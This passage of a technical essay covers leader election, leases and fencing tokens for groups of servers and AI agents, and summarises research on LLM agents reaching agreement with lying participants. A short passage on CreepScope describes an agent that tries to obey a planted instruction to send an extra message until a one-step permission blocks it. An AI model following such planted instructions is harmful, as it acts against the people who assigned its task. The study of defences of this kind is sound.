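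Most experiments take the list as given. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), lying agents could not forge identities, block messages or send different messages to different agents, so the results don't show how well a group would withstand double voting.

### Errors in common

The 3f + 1 rule also depends on a believable limit on f. For machines, engineers usually argue that separate computers fail for separate reasons. Suppose four agents vote on whether A has lost its authority, and each misreads the evidence in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, two or more err in about 1.4% of cases. In a group of seven, which tolerates two errors, three or more err in about 0.4%. But if all the agents are copies of one model and misread the same evidence in the same way, the group is wrong in 5% of cases however many voters it has. Real copies probably fall between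 these two cases, since their outputs vary at random, but adding copies can't remove the errors they share.

Different models can also share an error. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a mathematics question with 17, 17 and 13. The right answer is 13, and the majority shifts to it after the agents exchange their reasoning. Changing answers is useful here, but a leader election depends on voters not changing their votes. Models differed greatly in how often they changed answers. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the small model Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 of 100 answers after seeing those of other agents, while DeepSeek-R1 changed one.

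Ruan and colleagues built a protocol, Aegean, that accepts an answer only after agreement has lasted, and it assumes that agents may stop but never break the protocol. Aegean suits a search for good answers, but for an election it is simpler to have ordinary software store each agent's first vote in each epoch and reject any later one.

Giving better agents more weight could improve a vote, but it requires a way to set the weights. In Gifford's scheme they were fixed in advance. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that weights each answer by the confidence the answering agent reports. Each group had four strong agents, two weak ones, and an adversary that always claimed full confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, in a network where every agent could reach every other, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69% to 14% after they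 consulted each other. With the paper's own method, in which each agent scores the answers it receives and discards the worst, accuracy stayed at 69.5%. But that method relies on questions with a right answer that the receiver can try to check. Choosing a leader usually has no right answer, and the voters only need to choose the same leader.

### Experiments on elections and agreement

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gave groups of 4, 8 and 16 language-model agents five classic problems from distributed computing, including leader election. Each agent could message only its neighbours in a network, so information for more distant agents had to be passed along. All agents sent their messages simultaneously, in enough rounds for any two agents to exchange information. At the end, the software asked each agent whether it was the leader. A run succeeded if exactly one agent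 answered yes, so two leaders or none counted as a failure. In consensus, another of the five problems, all agents had to name the same value, 0 or 1.

| Model | Leader election solved | Consensus solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 98% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 99% |
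| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 69% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. The conditions were also easy, as every message arrived and every agent tried to help. In a network of 100 agents, tested only with Gemini 2.0 Flash, success on all five tasks fell to nearly zero. The transcripts suggest some reasons. Agents often settled on a common strategy too late, or followed one without telling anyone. They also tended to accept what their neighbours told them, including false statements about the network, so one agent's mistake could spread to the rest.

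Del Giudice and colleagues ran a newer election experiment with groups of 9, 12 and 25 agents based on open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-4.7-Flash. In each round, every agent cast one vote and sent a message to two others of its choice. The group succeeded if a single candidate got at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. The researchers ran each set-up 50 times and varied whether the agents could see each agent's model family. When they could, agreement followed family lines, though nothing in the task rewarded this. Agreement also followed the labels when they were false or were just colour names. With true labels, elections took about 1.4 times as many rounds, and the success rate was 4% lower in groups of nine and about 15% lower in groups of 25.

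This matters for shared errors, because mixing models from several makers is an obvious way to make faults more independent. The researchers advise hiding the labels from the agents and letting only the coordinating software keep them. But their game could not produce two leaders in one round, since the software counted one vote per agent and required three quarters of the votes. It measured how easily agents reach a decision, which is a question of availability.

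Reaching agreement is harder for small models. Berdoz and colleagues asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, based on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, to agree on a number between 0 and 50 that one of them had started with. The agents had up to 50 rounds, and a run ended early if two thirds voted to stop. The first 600 runs included no lying agents, yet only 41.6% ended in valid agreement (67.4% with the larger model and 15.8% with the smaller). Mentioning in the prompt that liars might be present lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Agreement became rarer still when the researchers added one to four lying agents to eight honest ones. Most failed runs ran out of rounds, and the honest agents rarely settled on different numbers. In a leader election, running out of rounds is the less dangerous failure, because it leaves the group with no new leader rather than two.

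Anand and Pappas tested whether the 3f + 1 rule predicts such failures. They used 15 honest agents, all based on Llama-3.2-3B, and a growing number of liars that proposed numbers near the ends of the range. Under the rule, some method can bring agreement with up to seven liars, but the agents' own method often failed with far fewer. In one set of ten trials with two liars, they agreed once. The researchers then added ordinary code that removed the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, as many at each end as there were liars. The agents then agreed in all ten trials. The filter also worked with more than seven liars, but only because these liars proposed extreme numbers. Liars who stayed within the range of the honest agents' proposals could have evaded it.

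The filter sorts numbers, so it can't choose between candidates. But the experiment supports a division of labour that would also suit elections, in which the model can propose a candidate and ordinary code sends, stores and counts the votes. The 3f + 1 rule means only that a correct method exists, and a prompt may not produce it.

Few of these experiments involve a faulty network. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) is an exception, and studies teams of agents that defend an area against intruders while some messages go missing. Random loss of individual messages changed the share of successful intrusions by no more than two percentage points. That is encouraging for noisy links, but a partition blocks every message between two groups, so resending doesn't help.

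Messages can also disappear inside an agent. *CypherMAS* (2026) tested how well agents pass messages through networks of 25 agents. GLM-5.2, a large open model, was almost perfect, while two small Qwen3.5 models succeeded less than 10% of the time on most layouts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models failed almost completely because they could not send several messages in one step. An agent that received two requests handled one and dropped the other, and the group got stuck. If the dropped request had been for a vote, the candidate could not have told this agent from a dead one.

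Slow reasoning has the same effect. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Ruan and colleagues measured an average of 5.8 seconds per round for the fastest of three models and 370.6 seconds for the slowest. Under the payments service's ten-second timeout, an agent that reasons for six minutes would lose its leadership before it finished, unless the program around the model sends the heartbeats. But those heartbeats show only that the program is running, so they would continue even if the model were stuck.

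## Leases, authority that ends by the clock

After winning epoch 8, C knows that no other node can win it, but it doesn't know whether A has stopped paying. With a lease, C can know this without any message from A. A lease gives a node authority for a fixed time, unless the grantor extends it. C has to wait for A's lease to expire, but it doesn't have to find out whether A is dead.

### A lease on a file

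In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the method for workstations without disks that fetched files from a shared server. Each workstation kept copies of the files it had read to save time, but a copy went out of date when someone else changed the file. Some earlier systems checked with the server before every read, which was slow. Others relied on the server to notify every workstation of a change, which failed if a message went missing.

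Under a lease, the server sends the file with a promise that, for the next 10 seconds, nobody will change it without the workstation's approval. If the workstation needs the file again after 5 seconds, it uses its copy without contacting the server. After 10 seconds it must ask for an extension, and the server sends a new copy if the file has changed. When someone wants to change the file, the server asks each leaseholder for approval, and a holder that approves discards its copy. If a holder doesn't answer, the server waits for that holder's lease to run out and then makes the change. Meanwhile, the server grants no new leases on the file, because a steady stream of readers could otherwise postpone the change forever.

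The server doesn't need to determine whether a silent workstation has crashed or is only cut off, because the workstation's right to use the copy ends at the same time either way. To recover from its own crash, the server only needs to have stored the length of the longest lease it has granted, and to wait that long after restarting before it accepts any changes.

Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the Andrew file system, which in effect granted leases that never expired. If Andrew's server could not reach a workstation, it let a file change go ahead anyway, and the workstation could keep using the old copy until its next routine check, which might be ten minutes away.

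### How long a lease should last

A long lease saves messages, while a short one reduces the wait when a holder fails to answer. Gray and Cheriton call the length of a lease its term, and they built a small model to choose it. N workstations share one file. Each reads it R times a second and writes it W times a second, and S of them hold a copy whenever a write occurs. If a workstation can use its lease for t seconds, each extension covers the read that prompted it and about Rt more. An extension takes a request and a reply. A write takes S messages, because the server sends one request to all holders at once and gets S − 1 replies (the writer's own approval is implied). The server therefore handles this many messages per second:

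2NR / (1 + Rt) + NSW

Without leases, every read needs a check, which takes 2NR messages. Leases reduce the load if α = 2R/(SW) is greater than 1 and t is greater than 1/(R(α − 1)). This means that workstations must read the file often compared with how often they write it and how many of them share it, and the lease must be long enough to cover some repeated reads. A very short lease is worse than none, because the grant's travel time and an allowance for clock error can use up the whole lease. Writers may then have to wait for a lease that no reader could use.

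Gray and Cheriton applied the model to file traffic recorded on V, a research operating system, while a workstation recompiled a program. R was 0.864 reads a second. With a 10-second lease and no sharing, 1 + Rt is 9.64, so the checking traffic falls to about a tenth. Checking made up 30% of the server's traffic without leases, so total traffic fell by 27%. That is within 4.5% of its level with endless leases, so longer leases could save little more. On a slower network, with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, a 10-second lease made responses 10.1% slower than an endless one, and a 30-second lease made them 3.6% slower.

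The record came from a single workstation, so it contained no writes to shared files, and the results for those files are the model's estimates. The model also assumes that failures are too rare to affect the average response time. That is reasonable for cached files, but for a group of nodes, what happens after the leader fails matters most, so a ten-second lease may not be a good choice.

### When the holder has to stop

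For a lease to prevent split-brain, the holder must stop acting as leader before the lease expires on the grantor's clock. The two measure time on different clocks, and neither can see when the other received its message. Suppose each clock may run fast or slow by a fraction r, and the grantor promises not to give the authority to anyone else for T seconds.

1. The holder notes the reading of its own clock before it sends the request.
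2. The grantor receives the request at some later moment and starts counting T seconds.
3. If the grantor's clock runs fast by r, its T seconds take only T/(1 + r) seconds of true time.
4. If the holder's clock runs slow by r, it advances by only T(1 − r)/(1 + r) in that time.

The holder is therefore safe if it stops once its own clock has advanced by T(1 − r)/(1 + r) since the reading in step 1. With T = 10 seconds and r = 1%, that is 10 × 0.99/1.01, or 9.80 seconds.

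Message delays are harmless if the holder counts the lease from just before it sends the request, because the grantor cannot have started counting any earlier. Suppose the holder of a 10-second lease instead counted from when the grant arrived. If the request took 0.1 seconds to arrive and the reply took 3 seconds, the holder could still be acting at second 13, although the lease might have expired by the grantor's count at about second 10.

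Gray and Cheriton note that a fast clock at the grantor or a slow one at the holder can let two nodes act as leader at the same time. The opposite errors only end the holder's authority earlier than necessary.

An error of 1% is a generous allowance. *Can We Rely On Timers For Distributed Algorithms?*, a post from MongoDB's research group, estimates the worst case for an ordinary server. The quartz crystal in the server's clock is off by at most about 50 parts per million, and the software that corrects the clock can speed it up or slow it down by up to 1,000 parts per million. If both errors add up, r is 0.105%, and the holder of a 10-second lease can act for 9.98 seconds. The post concludes that a badly configured timer is a likelier cause of failure than ordinary drift. The formula doesn't protect against a badly configured timer, because it works only if the actual error stays within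 r.

### The wait and the pause

The drawback of a lease is that a successor may have to wait up to T before it can act. If A holds a 10-second lease and renews it every 2 seconds, 8 to 10 seconds of the lease remain when A crashes. Nothing can shorten this wait if A can't be reached. In the payments example, the lease would add no delay. The voters last renewed A's lease before the partition at second 0, so it ends by second 10, and C doesn't win the election until second 11. A has to stop 9.80 seconds after it sent its last successful request, so it never sends the payment order that it sent at second 13 in the original example.

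A shorter lease reduces the wait, but A then has to renew more often, and a shorter interruption can make a healthy leader lose its authority. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running AI agents on servers and devices, includes a small test of expiry. Programs registered routes, the directory entries callers use to find them, with five-second leases. In ten pairs of runs, one program renewed every two seconds and the other never did. The renewed routes were present in all 240 checks, while the others disappeared between 5.004 and 5.289 seconds after registration. The test checked only the list of routes and never called the programs behind them. A program can keep working after its route expires, so the route disappearing on time doesn't prove that the program has stopped.

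Even with perfect clocks, a node can act after its lease has expired. Suppose A checks its clock at second 9.5, finds the lease still valid, and then freezes. C takes over at second 11 and pays out the 100. A resumes at second 13 and sends its own payment order, because it has already checked the lease. A second check just before sending would leave less time for this to happen, but A could freeze after that check too. The network can also delay an order that A sent in time. This problem is central to the dispute over Redis locks that Kleppmann's critique started.

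A margin helps if actions have a known maximum length. If a payment never takes more than two seconds, A can refuse to start one during the last two seconds of its lease. But A could pause for any length of time, so the margin makes an overlap less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Reads are easier to protect than payments. According to the MongoDB post, a leader answering a read needs to hold the lease only at some moment between receiving the request and replying. If A looks up a balance under a valid lease and then freezes, its reply arrives late, but the read is still consistent because the balance was correct at some point while the client was waiting. A payment takes effect when it reaches the bank, and the lease may have ended by then.

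Even when a leader obeys its lease, its successor may not know which actions it completed. A might pay withdrawal 51 at second 9 and crash before recording the payment. At second 11, C can be certain that A is no longer acting, but it doesn't know whether the customer has been paid. C has to ask the bank before it repeats the order.

### Leader leases in Raft

In databases that use Raft, leases are useful mainly for reads, because a stale leader can still answer with old data unless it checks with a majority each time. *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025) reports that MongoDB's public cloud service runs about 200,000 Raft groups. Half of them have an election each week, and about half of those elections are unplanned. Checking with a majority on every read is a lot of extra work to guard against an event that is so rare in any single group.

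Diego Ongaro sketched a leader lease in his doctoral thesis on Raft. It relies on a rule that a node refuses to vote for a new leader if it has heard from the current one within a set period, the election timeout. The leader notes the time before sending each heartbeat. Once a majority has replied, no rival can win until one election timeout after that time, because any majority includes a node that replied and is still refusing to vote. Until then, the leader can answer reads without contacting the other nodes. It stops a little early to allow for clock drift.

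According to Davis and colleagues, the sketch left out so many details that programmers often got them wrong. In HashiCorp's version of Raft, a new leader may have no record that its predecessor has a lease. The version in etcd, a widely used store for configuration data, miscalculates when leases end. Users reported the HashiCorp bug in 2016 and the etcd bug in 2024, and both were still open when Davis and colleagues wrote. Other versions are safe but slow to recover, and one in the database TiDB leaves a 10-second gap after a leader fails.

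A lease can also keep a faulty leader in place. If a leader's disk fails but its network connection works, it can keep sending heartbeats and renewing its lease while storing nothing, and the group never replaces it. According to a review of *Scalable Leader Leases for Multi Consensus Groups in CockroachDB*, CockroachDB addresses this by requiring a node to write to its disk before it can send the heartbeat that supports its leases, so a node with a stalled disk soon loses them.

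Davis and colleagues' LeaseGuard protocol solves the same problem using the log, the ordered list of writes that a Raft leader copies to the other nodes.

1. The leader marks every log entry with the time.
2. Once a majority has stored an entry, the leader can answer reads alone until the entry is Δ old, where Δ is the length of the lease. Each further write extends the lease.
3. The group may elect a new leader at any time, even during the old lease.
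4. The new leader can't confirm any write until the newest entry it has from an earlier leader is more than Δ old.

Raft guarantees that a new leader has every entry its predecessor confirmed, so the new leader can determine from those entries when the old lease ends, without needing an extra message. A leader that can't store new entries can't extend its lease.

Suppose Δ is 10 seconds, A confirmed its last write just before the partition, and C wins an election at second 3. C accepts new writes immediately and copies them to D and E, but it confirms them to clients only after second 10. This avoids a rush of waiting requests when the old lease ends. C can also answer most reads before second 10. A may also be answering reads, but both give the same answers because neither can confirm a change.

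The exception is data affected by entries that A sent shortly before the cut. Suppose one of these entries is a deposit, and C can't tell whether A confirmed it. If A did, a balance from C that leaves out the deposit would be out of date. If A didn't, and C includes the deposit, a client could see the new balance from C and then the old one from A. C therefore refuses reads of that account until the old lease ends.

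Davis and colleagues tested this by crashing the leader of a group of three servers with a one-second lease. In the half second between the election and the end of the old lease, 9,930 of the clients' 10,000 attempted reads succeeded. The new leader had 37 entries of uncertain status. In simulations, fewer reads succeeded when most of the traffic concerned a few popular items, because an uncertain entry was then more likely to affect the item a client wanted. The lease also raised the write rate to about 10,000 a second, from about 1,000 when the leader checked with a majority before every read, because reads and writes no longer competed for the network.

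The basic version of the protocol needs only timers, with an allowance ε for the error they can build up during Δ. A leader stops answering reads when its last confirmed entry is Δ − ε old, and a successor waits until its predecessor's last entry is Δ + ε old. For C to answer reads during A's lease, however, the nodes need clocks with a known maximum error, such as those Amazon now offers in its data centres. With timers alone, two successors elected in quick succession can calculate different end times for A's lease, because each started its timer when it received A's entry. If a clock's error exceeds the stated maximum, a stale leader may return old data while its successor confirms new writes.

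These tests covered reads and writes within the group. A payment order leaves the group, so LeaseGuard's arguments don't cover it. Before sending the order, A would have to check its lease, and a pause after that check would be as dangerous as before.

### Time limits and operation limits for agents

An AI agent's lease can take the form of a credential with an expiry time. If the service that accepts the credential checks the time itself, the agent can't use the credential after it expires, even if the agent has been paused or the model ignores the deadline. But if someone withdraws the agent's authority early, the credential still works until it expires, and a fast agent can do a lot in that time.

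Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that agents performing more than about ten operations a second should hold credentials that expire after a fixed number of operations rather than a fixed time. An agent that reaches the limit must ask for a new credential. Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity-management company Okta, compared four methods in a simulation, which used no real agents or credentials and measured time in steps called ticks. For two of the three scenarios, the table shows how many operations the agents performed after the authority had withdrawn their permission.

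| Method | One agent, 100 operations per tick | Ten agents, each acting in about half of all ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the withdrawal at once | 500 | 14.9 |
| Agent checks at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 |
| Lease | 6,000 | 29.9 |
| Operation budget | 50 | 32.3 |

In the first scenario, the lease lasted 60 ticks and the budget was 50 operations. The authority withdrew permission at tick 0, with the whole lease left to run. At 100 operations per tick, the agent could therefore perform 60 × 100 = 6,000 operations under the lease, compared with 50 under the budget. The software follows these rules exactly and ten runs gave identical results, so the simulation confirms the multiplication but adds little evidence about real systems. The agreement is also imperfect for the agent that checks at intervals, because Parakhin gets the predicted 2,400 by assuming a network delay of one tick, although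 the scenario's delay is five.

The 120-fold difference between 6,000 and 50 operations comes from comparing a long lease with a small budget. At 100 operations per tick, a budget of 50 lasts half a tick, and the 60-tick lease lasts 120 times as long. A half-tick lease would also limit the agent to 50 operations, by Parakhin's formula of speed multiplied by lease length.

The scenario with ten agents supports this reading. The lease lasted 120 ticks and the budget was 60 operations, which an agent acting in half of all ticks would use up in about 120 ticks. With these similar lifetimes, the lease allowed slightly fewer unauthorized operations than the budget, 29.9 on average against 32.3, and its results varied much less from run to run. In the third scenario, Parakhin reports a 184-fold advantage for the budget, but the lease there was set to 3,000 ticks and the simulation stopped after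 300, so the lease could not expire during the run.

A small budget, like a short lease, requires the agent to contact the authority more often. Parakhin puts this overhead at 2%, because one operation in 50 needs a renewal, and assumes that a renewal takes one tick. The fast agent would use up its budget in half a tick, then wait a whole tick for the next one unless it asked early.

A budget needs no clock, and it limits how many operations an agent can perform even when nobody knows how fast the agent will act. If an agent that normally performs one operation a second starts performing a thousand a second, a 10-second lease allows 10,000 operations, while a budget of 50 still allows 50.

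But under an operation budget, a successor can't know when the old holder has finished. If A has three payments left when the partition begins, it may make them within a second, or freeze and make them tomorrow. However long C waits, A may still have payments to make. This is decisive for a leader, because C needs a time after which it can act. In the scenario with ten agents, withdrawn permission stayed in use for up to 37 ticks on average under the budget, against 20 under the lease. Even a few operations can do harm, since one payment is enough to overdraw the joint account, and Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could use its budget on the most damaging operations. Parakhin also leaves split-brain to future work.

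A credential could carry both limits, such as 10 seconds and 50 operations, and expire when it reaches either one. The operation limit would limit how much a runaway agent can do, and C would know from the time limit how long to wait.

The smallest budget is a single step. *CreepScope* (2026) tested this with an agent, based on the language model Qwen2, that had to send one message and then met a planted instruction to send another. The agent tried to obey in all 12 hostile runs. Three kinds of lasting permission let the second message through in all nine of their runs. Permission that ended after one step blocked it in all three of its runs, and the agent then completed its remaining task. The runs under each policy were copies of the same case with identical results, so this is closer to one demonstration than to 12 tests. It shows that a step limit can stop a misdirected agent whose original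 task was legitimate. The limit would not help with two leaders, because A's one permitted step could be the payment.

### Models that outlast their leases

A lease suits a program that acts quickly and can predict how long it needs. Language models often take seconds or minutes to answer, and the time varies with the task and the load on the provider's machines.

*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) reports this problem in a system where several agents edit shared documents. To change a document, an agent obtains an exclusive lock with a default lease of 30 seconds. If the finished text doesn't arrive in time, the system treats the agent as crashed, restores the last saved version and releases the lock. In benchmarks on slowed-down cloud machines, where the model's provider sometimes took more than 20 seconds to respond, the lease ran out before the model had finished writing, and the system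 discarded a valid change. The paper says this happened consistently but gives no failure rate.

This is a loss of availability and work, not split-brain. Parakhin found no principled way to choose the lease length, because that would require knowing how often a response takes longer than any given time. A single length is also hard to defend because response times differ between models. A 30-second lease would be ample for the fastest model that Ruan and colleagues timed but far too short for the slowest, which took about six minutes per round. A ten-minute lease would be long enough for both, but after a crash it would lock everyone else out of the document for up to ten minutes.

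Ordinary software around the model could keep renewing a short lease while the model works, but, like heartbeats sent this way, the renewals would continue even if the model got stuck. In Raft, LeaseGuard addresses this problem by extending the lease only when the leader makes progress. For an agent, the software could renew the lease only after the model produces new text or finishes a step. The lease would then expire if the model stopped responding, but not if it kept producing text without making progress.

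Slow models also widen the gap between checking a lease and acting on it. A database server usually loses its lease in that gap only if it pauses for unusually long. An agent can create the same gap during normal work if it checks its lease, reasons for six minutes and then orders a payment. The software that carries out tool calls should therefore check the time against the lease's expiry immediately before each call, even if the model has just checked the lease.

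Renewals can fail even when the holder is healthy. An AI-agent system called *LeaseGuard* (2026), unrelated to the Raft protocol of the same name, decides whether one agent may run an operation that would destroy another's work. In scripted tests it blocked every unauthorized attempt and allowed every legitimate one, taking less than a tenth of a millisecond on average to decide. But when a healthy task missed a renewal, the system let another agent destroy the task's work as soon as the lease expired. The paper recommends more reliable renewal, or checking the task's health before its protection ends. A health check would help if the renewal message was lost by chance. During a partition, the check would get no reply either, and the system would still have to either wait indefinitely or take over from a task that may still be alive.

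### A lease that agents can race

Teams that use several coding agents often give each task a lease, so that another agent can take over if the first one disappears. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that "a lease is not write authority". When the lease expires, the scheduler can reassign the task, but the expiry doesn't show that the first agent has stopped. That agent may resume after a pause, or a change it sent before the deadline may arrive afterwards. The scheduler can't prevent this by checking when it hands out the task, because the partition has made the scheduler's record of which agents are alive unreliable.

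*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with leases of this kind at MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. Five automated processes, which the paper calls loops, plan changes to the company's software, write them, review them, release them for testing and tidy up the records. The loops coordinate through GitHub instead of sending each other messages. Each one reads the current state of a task, claims it with a lease, does its part and records the result. A loop may write only while it owns an unexpired lease for that task and stage.

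The lease is a marker in the shared records. A loop looks for an existing marker, adds its own, then reads the record again to check that it is the owner. Pang and colleagues concede that the protocol is cooperative and that two loops can still race between reading and writing the records. Suppose an agent confirms that it owns a task 9.9 seconds into a 10-second lease, then takes a minute to write its change. Another agent finds the lease expired, claims the task and starts the same work. Both have followed the procedure, and nothing in the records blocks the late write. Pang and colleagues therefore describe having a single writer as something to monitor rather than a guarantee.

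A database that compares and updates the lease in one indivisible step would prevent two agents from claiming the same free task, but it wouldn't stop the first agent from finishing after its lease expires.

Before creating anything, a loop also looks for signs that an earlier attempt has already created it. Each record carries the task, the stage and the exact code version, so a repeated attempt can recognise the earlier result. These measures work well when an agent finishes its work but crashes before recording it. They are weaker against two live agents, because both can look, find nothing and then act.

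Approvals in the system are tied to a person, an action and a version of the code. When someone added a change to approved work, the workflow stopped and did not reuse the old approval or test results. An expiry time could not have caught this, since the approval might have been only minutes old.

Pang and colleagues examined 50 such records from 26 tasks. Five proposed changes reached a lock for test release; three went ahead and two stopped. The paper doesn't report how often two loops raced for a task, and with so few cases, a lack of reported collisions would be weak evidence that the risk is low. The company also limits the possible damage by requiring a human decision before any loop releases software to customers. A duplicate made by two racing agents can therefore waste work or confuse a test, but it can't reach a customer unless a person approves its release.

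## Fencing tokens, letting the resource refuse a stale leader

A lease stops a leader only if the leader checks the time, and a frozen leader can't. A fencing token instead lets the protected resource refuse requests from a stale leader. The token is the epoch number, which the leader sends with every request, and the resource refuses requests from older epochs. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, recommends tokens wherever two simultaneous lock holders could damage data, and notes that the database HBase used to be vulnerable to this fault.

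### A paused leader meets the rule

In the payments example, suppose a leader orders a payment by writing the order and the new balance to the database in one request, and the bank pays only the orders it finds there. Leader A holds a ten-second lease in epoch 7.

| Second | Event | Highest token in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A reads the balance: 100 | 7 |
| 9.5 | A finds its lease still valid, then freezes | 7 |
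| 10 | A's lease ends | 7 |
| 11 | C becomes leader in epoch 8 | 7 |
| 12 | C sends token 8, then reads the balance: 100 | 8 |
| 13 | C orders a payment of 100 with token 8 | 8 |
| 14 | A resumes and orders a payment of 100 with token 7 | 8 |

The database refuses A's order because 7 is lower than 8, so only 100 leaves the bank. The refusal is also A's first sign that the group has replaced it.

The database follows a short rule:

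1. If a request's token is lower than the stored number, refuse the request.
2. If the two are equal, carry out the request, since a leader sends many requests in one epoch.
3. If the token is higher, store it as the new number and carry out the request.

The comparison and the write must form one indivisible step. If the database compared the numbers and wrote a moment later, C's order could be written in between, and A's would still go through. The database must also keep the number on disk with the data, or it could lose the number in a restart and accept token 7 again. Restoring a backup made before second 12 would have the same effect. If different leaders manage different sets of accounts, the database needs a separate number for each set.

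The rule doesn't depend on a clock or on any limit to pauses or message delays. It needs numbers that rise with every new leader, and Kleppmann points out that producing them is harder than it looks. A counter on a single server is lost if that server fails, and counters on several servers can fall out of sync, so the servers probably need a full agreement protocol to generate the numbers. The group's majority vote already provides them.

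Leaders also have to send the tokens they received. If a faulty A sent token 9, the database would accept the order and then refuse everything from C.

### When the old leader's order arrives first

The table would end differently if C read the balance at second 12 without sending its token and A resumed at second 12.5, before C's order. The highest number in the database would still be 7, so the database would accept A's payment and set the balance to 0. At second 13 it would also accept C's payment, because 8 is higher than 7. In total, 200 would have left the bank even though every request satisfied the rule.

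C can prevent this by registering token 8 with the database and waiting for confirmation that it has been stored before reading the balance. If A's order arrives before the token is stored, C reads a balance of 0 and declines the second withdrawal. If A's order arrives afterwards, the database refuses it. For this account, the handover therefore happens when the database stores the token, not when C wins the vote.

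### Several resources

Suppose the payments service also keeps receipts in a separate file store. C has registered with the database but hasn't reached the file store. A resumes and sends a payment order and a receipt, both with token 7. The database refuses the order, but the file store accepts the receipt, so the customer has a receipt for a payment that never happened.

C should therefore register with every resource before it starts work that involves more than one of them. If it can't reach the file store, it has to wait or limit itself to work that needs no receipts. If C's list omits a resource, A can keep writing to that resource for as long as A runs.

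Registering everywhere doesn't prevent half-finished work. A may have ordered a payment in epoch 7 and frozen before writing the receipt. When A resumes, the file store correctly refuses the receipt, so the payment has none. C has to look for such unfinished work and complete it.

### Tokens, version numbers and request keys

Databases often check two other values that look like fencing tokens. A version number changes whenever a record changes. A writer sends the version it read, so the database can refuse the write if the record has changed since. A request key, also called an idempotency key, identifies one requested action, so that repeating the request has no further effect.

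| Value | Request it stops | Request it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fencing token | One from an older leader | The current leader's accidental repeat |
| Version number | One based on an outdated reading | A stale leader's, if it has just read the record |
| Request key | A repeat of a completed action | A stale leader's new action |

A version number alone would have protected the joint account. A and C both read the same version of the balance, so the second write would have failed. But if A resumed, read another customer's record and paid that customer, the version would match, and the payment would go through even though A was no longer leader.

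A payments service needs both fencing tokens and request keys. Request keys help when A and C both try to carry out withdrawal 51. If A paid it in epoch 7 and the record of the payment was lost, C's order still carries a valid token, and only the key shows that the customer already has the money. Request keys would not have helped with the joint account, because the two owners made separate requests with different keys.

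*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise gives each task an epoch for the worker's authority, a record of the input the worker saw, and an identity for each outside effect. If a worker dies after causing an effect but before recording it, its replacement retries with the same identity. The receiving system then has to recognise the repeat or make someone work out what happened.

### Chubby's sequencers

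Google was an early user of this kind of check. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a service that gives locks to Google's other programs, often so that they can choose a leader. Each Chubby installation usually has five servers, and a majority of them must store each record. Before Chubby, most of Google's distributed systems chose leaders by improvised methods if duplicate work was harmless, and otherwise relied on a human operator.

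Holding a Chubby lock on a file doesn't prevent other programs from changing the file. Google's engineers rejected locks that would prevent this, partly because they would have required larger changes to all the services they protect. The holder can instead request a sequencer, a string containing the lock's name, whether the lock is exclusive or shared, and a number that rises each time the lock goes from free to held. The holder sends this string with its requests, and the receiving server checks it. Burrows says that adding such a check to an existing system takes two statements and one extra parameter. A program acquires the lock and sends the number with each write, and the file server rejects any write with a number lower than the current one.

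A server can compare a sequencer with the latest one it has observed. This is the rule given above, so the server can still accept the old holder's requests until the new holder contacts it. Alternatively, the server can check the sequencer against its own copy of Chubby's records. Chubby protects these copies with leases like those of Gray and Cheriton, so the server shouldn't be relying on an old number after the lock has changed hands. This closes the gap, but makes the check depend on clocks again.

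Some of Google's servers couldn't check sequencers because, as Burrows writes, "important protocols evolve slowly". For these, Chubby offers a lock-delay, which stops anyone else from taking the lock for a set period of up to a minute after its holder dies or loses contact. Late requests from the old holder usually arrive within that time. Burrows calls the method imperfect, and the GitHub packets that took 90 seconds to arrive would have come after even the longest delay had ended.

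### The dispute over Redlock

Redlock is a method for obtaining a lock from five separate servers that run Redis, a data store. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, designed it to be safer than a lock on one server without being much more complicated. A client records the time and requests the lock from all five servers, sending a random value and a time limit. If a majority grants the lock, the client checks the time again and uses the lock only if enough time remains.

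In February 2016, Kleppmann argued that Redlock, the Redis locking algorithm, was unsafe when errors would be serious. A day later, antirez (2016) replied, disagreeing with him about clocks, pauses and tokens.

In Kleppmann's example of a clock error, client X obtains the lock from servers 1, 2 and 3. The clock on server 3 then jumps forward, so its copy of the lock expires early, and client Y obtains the lock from servers 3, 4 and 5. The two majorities share server 3, which has granted the lock to both clients. The same can happen if server 3 crashes before saving X's lock to disk and restarts immediately.

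In reply, antirez said that administrators should not move the clocks by hand and should set their time software to correct them gradually. He conceded that Redis should use the operating system's clock for measuring durations, which never jumps, and promised to add it. Redlock would then need only roughly accurate timers, and he considered an error of 10% acceptable. Ordinary server clocks are far more accurate than that. To handle crashes, he suggested either saving every lock to disk or making a crashed server wait until all old locks have expired. He claimed that without the disk writes, a few servers could handle hundreds of thousands of locks per second.

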